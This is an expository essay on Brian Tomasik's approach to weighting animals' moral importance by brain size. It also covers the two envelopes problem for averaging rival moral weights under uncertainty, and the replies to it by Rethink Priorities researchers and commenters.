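The experience of Joe, the half-converted man in Chalmers's thought experiment, could also fade in this way. His reds could stay bright while their quantity fell, and he would have nothing to notice. Bostrom says animals' experiences certainly differ from ours in quality, but that it isn't obvious they also differ in his sense of quantity. So we can't assume that a mouse's experience is a fraction of a person's.

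### Harry, Sam and the branch predictor

If a scientist moved half of your brain into another body and both halves recovered, the law would give the two people two votes. Tomasik suspects most of us would also feel more concern for the two than for the original one, even if not exactly twice as much. That favours counting individuals. His main argument for counting minds equally is that a signal's strength depends on what it competes with.

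Harry the Human is doing jumping jacks when 500 neurons signal pain in his knee. His brain also generates 500 "I like this" messages from the music and the exercise, so he isn't sure whether to stop. A minute later, only 50 neurons are signalling pain, and he decides the knee doesn't really hurt. Sam the Snail is moving toward an object that arouses him, and his brain is generating 5 "I like this" messages. An experimenter then shocks him, which generates 50 "ouch" messages, and he recoils at once. Both animals had 50 pain signals, but Harry barely noticed his, while Sam had one of his worst experiences in recent memory.

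Shulman replied that if you turned down all of Harry's pleasures and pains by a factor of ten, he would still make mostly the same choices, apart from losing some fine gradations. Yet he would remember his old experiences as stronger and more morally important. Tomasik answered that Sam would report the same if you turned down his. That is a fair reply, because we can't learn from either animal's memory how its pains compare with the other's. But Shulman's example still counts against the purely relative view, which implies that Harry lost only those gradations, when Harry would think his experiences had also come to matter less.

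Tomasik takes the relative view to its extreme with the example of a branch predictor, a small circuit in a computer's processor that guesses which way an if-then instruction will go so that the processor can start work early. If we treat it as an agent whose only goal is to guess right, it has two possible outcomes, and every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Pure equality would count a wrong guess as being as bad as the worst that can happen to a zebra, such as being torn apart while conscious, and Tomasik thinks this is plainly wrong. One could apply equality only above some minimum complexity, but then two nearly identical creatures on either side of the line would get very different treatment. He prefers a weight that rises continuously with complexity.

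(In a footnote he observes that you could describe the predictor's goal as minimising delay. The worst outcome would then be an infinite delay, which is much rarer. So even the claim that it is suffering its worst fate depends on which utility function we read into it.)

To consider raw size, Tomasik uses the China brain, a thought experiment in which a billion people pass messages to carry out the functions of a single mind. He thinks this mind matters about as much as one human brain if it does the same things at the same speed. It doesn't matter a billion times as much as a person, because the billion people already count separately. This is strong evidence of how he weighs size alone, but it applies less clearly to insects. The China brain has bigger parts than a human brain but the same functions, whereas a human has both more neurons and more functions than an insect.

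The case is also a problem for equality weighting, which requires counting individuals. Tomasik asks in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015) whether China minus one inessential citizen is a further mind with its own weight. Counting every subset of the atoms in the observable universe would give about 2^(10^80) candidate minds. Lacking a better method, he picks out the individuals that seem most distinct at each level of organisation, weights them by apparent sentience and adds them up.

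### From neurons to weights

A bee has about 950,000 neurons and a human has about 100 billion, by Tomasik's round figure. If minds counted strictly in proportion to their neurons, one human would be worth 105,263 bees. Tomasik thinks this is too many because a bee probably devotes a larger share of its brain to pain, evolution has forced it to run on compact code, and bigger brains repeat the same circuits many times. Researchers have counted 59 distinct behaviours in honeybee workers, 22 in North American moose and 123 in bottlenose dolphins.

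He also thinks that a brain's size matters less for a single injury than for a lifetime. His model treats a human brain as a million "insects" of 100,000 neurons each, and supposes that a tenth of them are suffering at any moment. Somebody punches the person in the face, and the number rises from 100,000 to 200,000. Then:

extra suffering = 200,000 − 100,000 = 10^5 = (10^6)^(5/6)

Tomasik takes this to suggest that the suffering from an injury grows as brain size to the power 5/6. Over ten ordinary minutes, by contrast, the person's brain contains 100,000 × 10 = 1 million insect-minutes of suffering, while a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one insect-minute. The ratio of suffering equals the ratio of brain sizes, so the suffering that comes from bringing an animal into existence grows linearly with brain size.

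The exponent of 5/6 is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. In the model, the punch adds a tenth of the brain's parts to those that are suffering. If it added a tenth in large brains of every size, the extra suffering would also grow linearly with brain size. The exponent is 5/6 only if the share shrinks as brains grow, from about 32% in a brain of 1,000 parts to 10% in a brain of a million. Tomasik has a reason to expect some shrinkage. When a rat is hurt, its high-level systems respond with suffering, but many of its subroutines may go on passing along information as before. However, he calls the examples contrived, and he cares more about a real insect than about an insect-sized piece of someone's brain.

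Tomasik's "quick-and-dirty" rule for comparing animals weights each one by n^α, where n is its number of neurons and α is between 0 and 1. A human has about 10^5 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that a human matters at most 10^2 times as much. Since (10^5)^(2/5) = 10^2, he proposes α = 2/5.

Tomasik doesn't apply the rule to other animals. The weights below come from applying it to published neuron counts, which are 86 billion for a human, or 17 billion without the cerebellum.

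| Animal | Neurons | Weight under the rule (human = 1) | Tomasik's made-up factor, as a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockroach | 1 million | 0.011 | 0.007 (for an insect) |
| Chicken | 220 million | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Elephant, whole brain | 257 billion | 1.5 | none given |
| Elephant, without cerebellum | 6.3 billion | 0.67 | none given |

The rule and the made-up factors roughly agree about insects, but a human is worth 11 chickens by the rule and at most 4 by the factors. No single α fits both animals, because matching the factor for chickens would take an α of about 0.23 and matching the one for insects would take about 0.44. Evidently something besides neuron number influenced his sense of how much a chicken matters.

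If minds are weighted by neuron count, whether an elephant counts for more than a person depends on whether the cerebellum is included. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and that the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Tomasik cites a few people who have lived their whole lives without a cerebellum, which is a fair reason to discount it.

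The exponent needn't be below 1. The number of possible connections in a network grows as the square of its size, and *on moral scaling laws* discusses a "naive sixth-order law" based on possible interactions between a brain's parts. It also discusses slower growth if only the interactions that actually occur matter. Tomasik used 2/5 to summarise an intuition about cockroaches and didn't mean it as a measurement.

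### Caring about size and individuals together

Because both sides appeal to him, Tomasik also considers simply caring about both. In Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* he writes the value of an organism with brain size s as:

V(s) = f(s) + w

Here f(s) is the part that depends on size, and w is a fixed amount for being a whole organism. He compares this to the US Congress, where states get House seats by population and two senators each regardless. He would set w so that one human's suffering counts as much as that of maybe thousands of insects. (That is at least ten times the ratio he gives elsewhere, which suggests how loosely he holds all these numbers.)

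Tomasik soon doubts the formula, because a fixed w treats very small creatures too much alike. If f is proportional to the number of neurons, with a human at 1 and an insect at 0.00001, and w is set so that a human counts as 1,000 insects, then w is about 0.00099. A bacterium, which has no neurons, would then count for 99% of an insect. He now finds it more plausible that value grows substantially with size but less than linearly, at least above some minimal threshold, which is similar to his earlier n^α rule.

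### The Moral Weight Project

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to base such numbers on evidence about animals. Its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022, compared species by welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare a being can have at a given time. An animal that can feel mild discomfort but never agony has a narrow range. According to the notes *Moral weights for animals*, the project assumed utilitarianism, hedonism, symmetry between good and bad feelings, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. It then multiplied the range by lifespan to get an animal's capacity for welfare, so the range alone can't be used to weigh one life against another.

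The researchers reviewed 90 traits in 11 species. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, they put pigs at about 52% of the human range and chickens at about 33%. Rethink Priorities' *welfare range estimates* describe the figures as placeholders, though the best available. The uncertainty is large, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869 for chickens. Tomasik's made-up 0.25 and the 0.09 from his rule both fall inside that interval. So does strict neuron counting, by which a human counts as much as 390 chickens, though it is barely above the 5th percentile. The methods differ more for smaller animals. The project's later book gives shrimp 8% of the human range, although they have about a millionth of our neurons, while Tomasik's rule would give them 0.4%.

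In its report on neuron counts, Rethink Priorities lists Tomasik among those who have suggested using them as a proxy for moral weight, but argues that they should be only one input among many. The proxy appeals partly because more neurons go with more intelligence, but nobody thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on a test. Intelligence may even blunt suffering, since it helps to know that a pain will soon be over. The evidence that extra neurons make feelings more intense is mixed. Some studies find a thicker cortex in people who are more sensitive to pain, but others find less volume in pain-related areas, and hundreds of imaging experiments have not produced a reliable way to identify pain from a brain scan. Feeling pain does take some minimum number of neurons, but bees show flexible thinking and play with very few, so it makes more sense to test an animal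 for such abilities than to infer them from a count.

This criticism applies most strongly to linear weighting, which Tomasik had already rejected. It also applies to his exponent, which changes how quickly weight grows with the number of neurons, but that number still determines the weight.

Brain size could still matter for a different reason. Rethink Priorities devoted a separate report to the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis, which it traces to Tomasik, Shulman and others. On this hypothesis, a brain contains subsystems with their own conscious states, which the person reporting their experiences can't access. If so, a human brain may contain several subjects, and probably more than a chicken's does. These extra subjects might add less moral weight than they seem to, because an injury can be terrible for an animal, like the hurt rat in Tomasik's example, while most of its subsystems are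 unaffected.

Later work has not made the estimates much firmer. In 2025, Rethink Priorities turned to AI systems with an early Digital Consciousness Model, which assesses them by combining several theories of consciousness. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare between species, but thinks that many effective altruists trust its numbers too much.

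Tomasik would have reservations about the assumption of unitarianism. The philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes two ways a raccoon could count for less than a person. Hitting the raccoon might cause less suffering, or it might cause just as much suffering but we give that suffering less weight. Unitarianism allows only the first, so Rethink Priorities has to attribute the whole gap to differences in how much the animals suffer. Tomasik thinks the distinction is blurry because he has no measure of suffering that doesn't already include how much we care. On his view, studying chickens can establish which of the 90 traits they have, but deciding how much each trait adds to the 33% is partly a moral choice.

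## Why rival moral weights cannot simply be averaged

Tomasik thinks that if a chicken's weight is partly a moral choice, someone who can't decide between two weights can't simply average them. We often do average uncertain amounts of money. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, so a coin toss that pays $10 or $20 has an expected value of $15. To explain why he thinks this method fails for moral weights, Tomasik compares the problem to an old puzzle about envelopes.

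One envelope contains $10 and another contains $20. You pick one without knowing which it is, and somebody offers to swap. Call the amount in your envelope X. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half of X or twice X, so its expected value seems to be:

½ · ½X + ½ · 2X = 1.25X

That isn't a good reason to swap, because you could say the same about the other envelope once you were holding it. The mistake is that X stands for two different amounts. X is $20 if the other envelope holds half as much as yours, and $10 if it holds twice as much. Swapping loses you $10 in the first case and gains you $10 in the second, so on average it makes no difference.

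### Two elephants and a human

In his essay on the problem for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines that two elephants and a human are about to feel some temporary pain. You can press one button to spare the human or another to spare both elephants. You think there is a 50% chance that every individual counts the same, and a 50% chance that weight is proportional to neurons, which makes an elephant worth a quarter of a human. (The quarter comes from an old estimate of 23 billion neurons. Tomasik knows the figure is wrong and keeps it so that the example still works.)

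Take the human as the unit. The two elephants are then worth 2 if individuals count equally, and 2 · ¼ = ½ if neurons decide:

½ · 2 + ½ · ½ = 5/4

So you should help the elephants. But if the pair of elephants is the unit, the human is worth ½ on the first view and 2 on the second. That also averages 5/4, so you should help the human. Each option looks 25% better when the other is used as the unit.

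With insects, too, the argument from high stakes works in both directions. If tiny brains count as much as ours, the world contains far more suffering, which seems to be a reason to act as though they do. DanielLC, a correspondent of Tomasik's, pointed out in 2009 that a great deal is also at stake if human brains count for vastly more than insect brains. Shulman noticed the resemblance to the two envelopes problem in 2013. Strict neuron counting wouldn't shift attention away from insects, because they have more neurons in total than humanity does. But someone could also give a small probability to the view that weight grows exponentially with neuron number. On that view, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other humans combined.

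### One utility function or two

Tomasik thinks the puzzle can be solved when you are unsure only about facts. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Suppose yours counts the neurons firing per second in certain pleasure-related parts of the brain, and you can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Scientists have measured the human, who scores 1. They haven't yet measured the elephants, but you think the pair is equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, which is higher than the human's, so creating them is the better choice. Treating the elephants' score as a fixed unit would repeat the mistake about X, because their score is the uncertain one.

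Now suppose you know all the facts about both brains and are torn between two utility functions. According to f₁, two elephants are worth half a human, and according to f₂ they are worth two humans. With the human at 1 in both, the averages are again 1.25 and 1. But multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change any choice it recommends, so you could just as well have used 1,000 × f₁:

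human: ½ · 1,000 + ½ · 1 = 500.5

two elephants: ½ · 500 + ½ · 2 = 251

The average now favors the human by about two to one, although neither of the views you are torn between has changed. Multiplying f₂ by a large number would make the average favor the elephants again. Tomasik thinks no multiplier is the right one, so he doesn't think the average means anything.

Tomasik suspects that the difficulty is easy to miss in the case of brain size because both views are utilitarian and seem to share a scale. It is more obvious for someone torn between utilitarianism and a strict ban on stealing, who would have to decide whether a theft scores −5, −100 or minus infinity. The same difficulty affects the priority Tomasik himself gives to suffering. In his example, Jim has a fairly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian gives Jim's happiness +10 and his suffering −1,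 while a negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. If we write that ratio as +10 and −100, Jim's life averages −40.5 across the two views, but if we write it as +0.1 and −1, the average is +4.05.

In Tomasik's chicken example, you give a 50% probability to a chicken mattering 2/3 as much as a human and 50% to its mattering 1/10 as much. On average, a chicken is then worth 0.38 of a human. The result changes if you use the chicken as the unit, a calculation Tomasik doesn't do. A human is then worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens, which averages 5.75, so a chicken is worth about 0.17 of a human. If you could spare either one person or four chickens the same pain, you would choose the chickens using the first average and the person using the second.

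Not every argument from large numbers has this flaw. Someone who gives each electron a tiny fixed weight and multiplies it by the number of electrons uses a single exchange rate. Their argument has the flaw only if they add that we should act as though electrons can suffer because more would then be at stake.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

Tomasik says the problem is the same as comparing utility between people, and he tries a rule from that debate. The zero-one rule scores the worst outcome as 0 and the best as 1 on every view. If all three individuals count equally, sparing the elephants scores 2/3 and sparing the human scores 1/3. If they count in proportion to their neurons, the human accounts for two thirds of the total and the scores are reversed. Averaged across the two views, both buttons score ½, so they rank equally under the rule.

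He doesn't accept the rule in general. If you were unsure whether only your own welfare matters or that of every animal on Earth does, the rule would probably favor selfishness, because it is much easier to move yourself a tenth of the way towards your best possible life than to do the same for all animals. The rule also doesn't work for a view on which outcomes can get better without limit.

Tomasik prefers to think of his brain as a moral parliament, in which rival views bargain over resources instead of being averaged. One faction would give a chicken a weight of 2/3 and another a weight of 1/10. They would divide his time and money, each backing its preferred projects, and make deals where both could gain.

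Tomasik says he hasn't read much of the literature on moral uncertainty, where philosophers have worked this idea out in more detail. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. In its basic form, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying one party's numbers by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. If failing to agree means that nobody presses a button, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the human and 2 × ½ = 1 for the elephants, so they tie again. The method removes the arbitrary multiplier, but somebody still has to decide what counts as failing to agree.

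Many donors do something simpler and split their money according to how likely they think each moral theory is. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive but show that it needs bargaining to work. In one of their cases, which closely resembles Tomasik's, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You are torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for less (a quarter as much in this case). You can use your bricks to block one shaft, which saves all the animals in it while the others drown. If you divide the bricks between the shafts, all the animals die. If you do nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive.

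Representatives of the two views would refuse to divide the bricks. Neither thinks doing nothing is best, but both prefer it to tossing a coin between the shafts, which would save only 5 giraffes and 10 canaries on average. Donations can go wrong in the same way. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is torn between wanting more people to be born and wanting fewer. If she splits her money between fertility and contraception programmes, the effects cancel out, whereas both views would approve of buying bed nets against malaria.

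### Chickens and grants

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy faced this problem in January 2018 while deciding how to divide grants between humans and animals. He compared an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken has at least 1% of a human's moral weight, with a human-centric view, on which it has none.

Karnofsky's method A measures value in improved human lives. Even a 10% chance that the animal-inclusive view is right then gives a chicken 0.1% of a human's weight. That would probably direct a great deal of money to helping chickens, because he estimated that campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. Method B measures value in improved chicken lives. A human is then worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so a 10% chance that the human-centric view is right has nearly the same effect as certainty.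 Karnofsky found method A more intuitive, but he had no clear principle for choosing it and thought the two views might have no common unit.

He proposed to divide the money into buckets, each following its own worldview, and to consider what deals the worldviews might make. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar and a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human one. Each dollar then does as much good as improving 5 human-years, whereas the best ordinary human charities need $500 to improve one. A rare opportunity then comes up to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million. At 2 human-years per dollar it still loses to the chickens on a single average, although it is about 1,000 times better than the usual human charity. Karnofsky's intuition was that one worldview should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good when another has such an unusual chance. (He also had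 practical reasons for diversifying, such as keeping staff who could work on many causes.)

### Fixing the human unit

Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, gives a principle for method A. Until about December 2023 he was very sceptical of such comparisons, partly because of Tomasik's essay. He now argues that we know how bad our own suffering is by having it, whichever theory of it is true. For example, people's headaches did not matter any less after scientists revised the human neuron count from 100 billion to 86 billion. He concludes that we should hold the value of human experience fixed and ask how much of the same thing a chicken has. Similarly, people valued water before they knew what it was, and when they learned that ice is water, they found that the world had more of it than they had thought.

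St. Jules also points out that chickens may not suffer at all. Anyone who uses the chicken as the unit but allows its weight to be zero ends up dividing by zero.

A commenter under his post wrote out what the argument assumes. Let pᵢ be the probability of theory i, rᵢ the weight it gives a chicken relative to a human, and Hᵢ the absolute value of human welfare if it is true. Then:

expected value of a chicken ÷ expected value of a human = Σ pᵢHᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢHᵢ

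St. Jules assumes that the human's value, Hᵢ, is the same on every theory, which gives 0.38 in Tomasik's chicken example. If the chicken's value is instead set to 1 on both theories, the human's is 1.5 on one and 10 on the other, and the formula gives 0.17. The commenter doubts that we can tell which assumption is right by feeling a pain. A theory of welfare may predict that stubbing your toe is ten times as bad as a papercut, but it doesn't predict how bad either is in absolute terms. St. Jules replies that the theories are all attempts to explain the same felt pains, and that we valued those pains before we had any theory. Physicists likewise kept talking about the same gravity when they moved from Newton's account to Einstein's.

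St. Jules doesn't claim that this solves everything. Someone who thinks a human pain may matter either half or twice as much as a human preference faces the two-envelopes problem within a single species. He would use each as the unit separately, then combine the results with something like a moral parliament. Another commenter worried that using humans as the unit gives too much influence to remote possibilities, such as artificial minds with a far greater capacity for experience than ours. St. Jules attributes this to maximising expected value in general. He argues that anyone who considers a 1% chance that chickens matter as much as humans too speculative to act on should also reject a programme for humans with a 1% chance of success.

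Derek Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, uses the human unit to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' welfare ranges. He agrees with Tomasik that some moral theories can't be averaged, but says the project never tried to average them. It assumed hedonism throughout, and its models differed in which traits they used as evidence of how strongly an animal feels. A large brain counts in these models only as evidence of stronger feelings. (One model, about higher and lower pleasures, did have an openly moral rationale, but Shiller says removing it would change little.) If he is right, the project resembles Tomasik's case with one utility function and a human who scores 1.

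In a comment under Shiller's post, Vasco Grilo showed how much the average depends on the choice of unit. He gave a weight of 1/12 to neuron counting, under which a human is worth 389 chickens, and the rest to the project's median, under which a human is worth about 3. A chicken is then worth 0.305 humans if the human is the unit, but 0.028 if the chicken is. Grilo suggested using the geometric mean, which gives 0.223 with either unit. Shiller answered that there is no right way to combine bare ratios, because a ratio can be high either because one quantity is large or because the other is small. That seems correct, since the geometric mean makes the answers consistent but doesn't supply the missing information about the Hᵢ.

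Shiller is more hopeful than Tomasik about comparing moral theories that overlap. Suppose one theory counts only pleasure and pain, and finds that an animal programme does 500 units of good and a human health programme does 1. A second theory agrees about pleasure and pain but also values human flourishing, which raises the health programme to 1,000. Because the theories agree about pain, and for the same reasons, we can average them and get 500 for the animal programme and 500.5 for the health programme. This would less clearly help with the elephants, where the two views agree that pain is bad but disagree about whether a bigger brain makes the same pain count for more.

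### The alien's unit

A commenter called titotal objected that an alien could use the same argument. Suppose you and a friend meet two aliens in space, and an accident leaves time to rescue only your friend or one of the aliens. Assume that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons. You think there is a 50% chance that an alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has ten times as many and a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many. On average, it has about three times as many as a human, so you should save the alien. The other alien reasons in the same way about humans and concludes that it should save your friend. Titotal thinks both of you must be wrong because the situation is so symmetrical.

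St. Jules had already discussed aliens in his post, where he says that each side measures value by its own kind of suffering and knows only what that kind is like, so the two sides have different evidence. He considers their disagreement no worse than one between two utilitarians who hold different theories of welfare. Shiller gives a similar answer, though he grants that the result is "a bit weird". This answer is somewhat convincing when the question is how an experience feels. It is much less convincing in titotal's example, where the only question is how many neurons each side has, since nobody can count their neurons by introspection.

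Lukas Finnveden tried to show that fixing the unit in this way costs you money. Imagine someone who has forgotten what any pleasure or pain is like. They have no reason to favour humans over aliens, so they accept a penny to favour humans. They then remember their human experiences, adopt the human unit, and pay two pennies to favour aliens instead. They could have predicted the loss from the start. St. Jules replies that real people are never in this position, because they have had human experiences all along.

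Shiller replies that the story requires strange starting beliefs. If human and alien experiences could each be worth only N or N/2, and one is worth twice the other, then discovering that yours is worth N tells you that the alien's is worth N/2, so you would no longer think half and double equally likely. Finnveden accepts this, but says that anyone relying on it should state how good or bad they expected experience to be before having any, and whether human experience turned out to be a surprise. He has never seen anyone try, and suspects this is because the question makes no sense. Finnveden's argument seems stronger, because Shiller's solution needs those starting beliefs and nobody has a principled way to choose them.

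### Whether there is a fact to be unsure about

St. Jules and Shiller both treat a chicken's suffering as a fact we could in principle discover. Tomasik, an anti-realist about consciousness, thinks there is no such fact. If you know everything a chicken's brain does and still hesitate between moral weights of 2/3 and 1/10, you are choosing between two utility functions, and the multiplier is again arbitrary.

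Tomasik and Shulman commented on Shiller's post before he published it. Shiller reports in a footnote that they think which states count as suffering is a moral question. He accepts that if nothing further lies behind the traits in the project's models, asking how much a chicken suffers is really asking how we want to classify its states. That would make the project less valuable, though he calls it a problem with the project's foundations and aims, not its method. He also thinks the view suits insects better than chickens, since we can be fairly confident that insects lack the kind of state that underlies our consciousness.

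Tomasik could still decide to treat the value of his own pain as fixed. People tend to judge their pain equally bad whatever they think it consists of, and St. Jules relies on this when he extends his approach, more tentatively, to philosophers who think consciousness is partly an illusion. But an anti-realist could just as easily fix the mouse's value instead. The argument about Mouse and Mouse+ starts with that value and adds something for the extra machinery, which makes the mouse the natural unit. If no fact settles how much the mouse suffers, choosing which value to fix is also a moral decision, and in the chicken example the result is either 0.38 or 0.17 depending on that choice.
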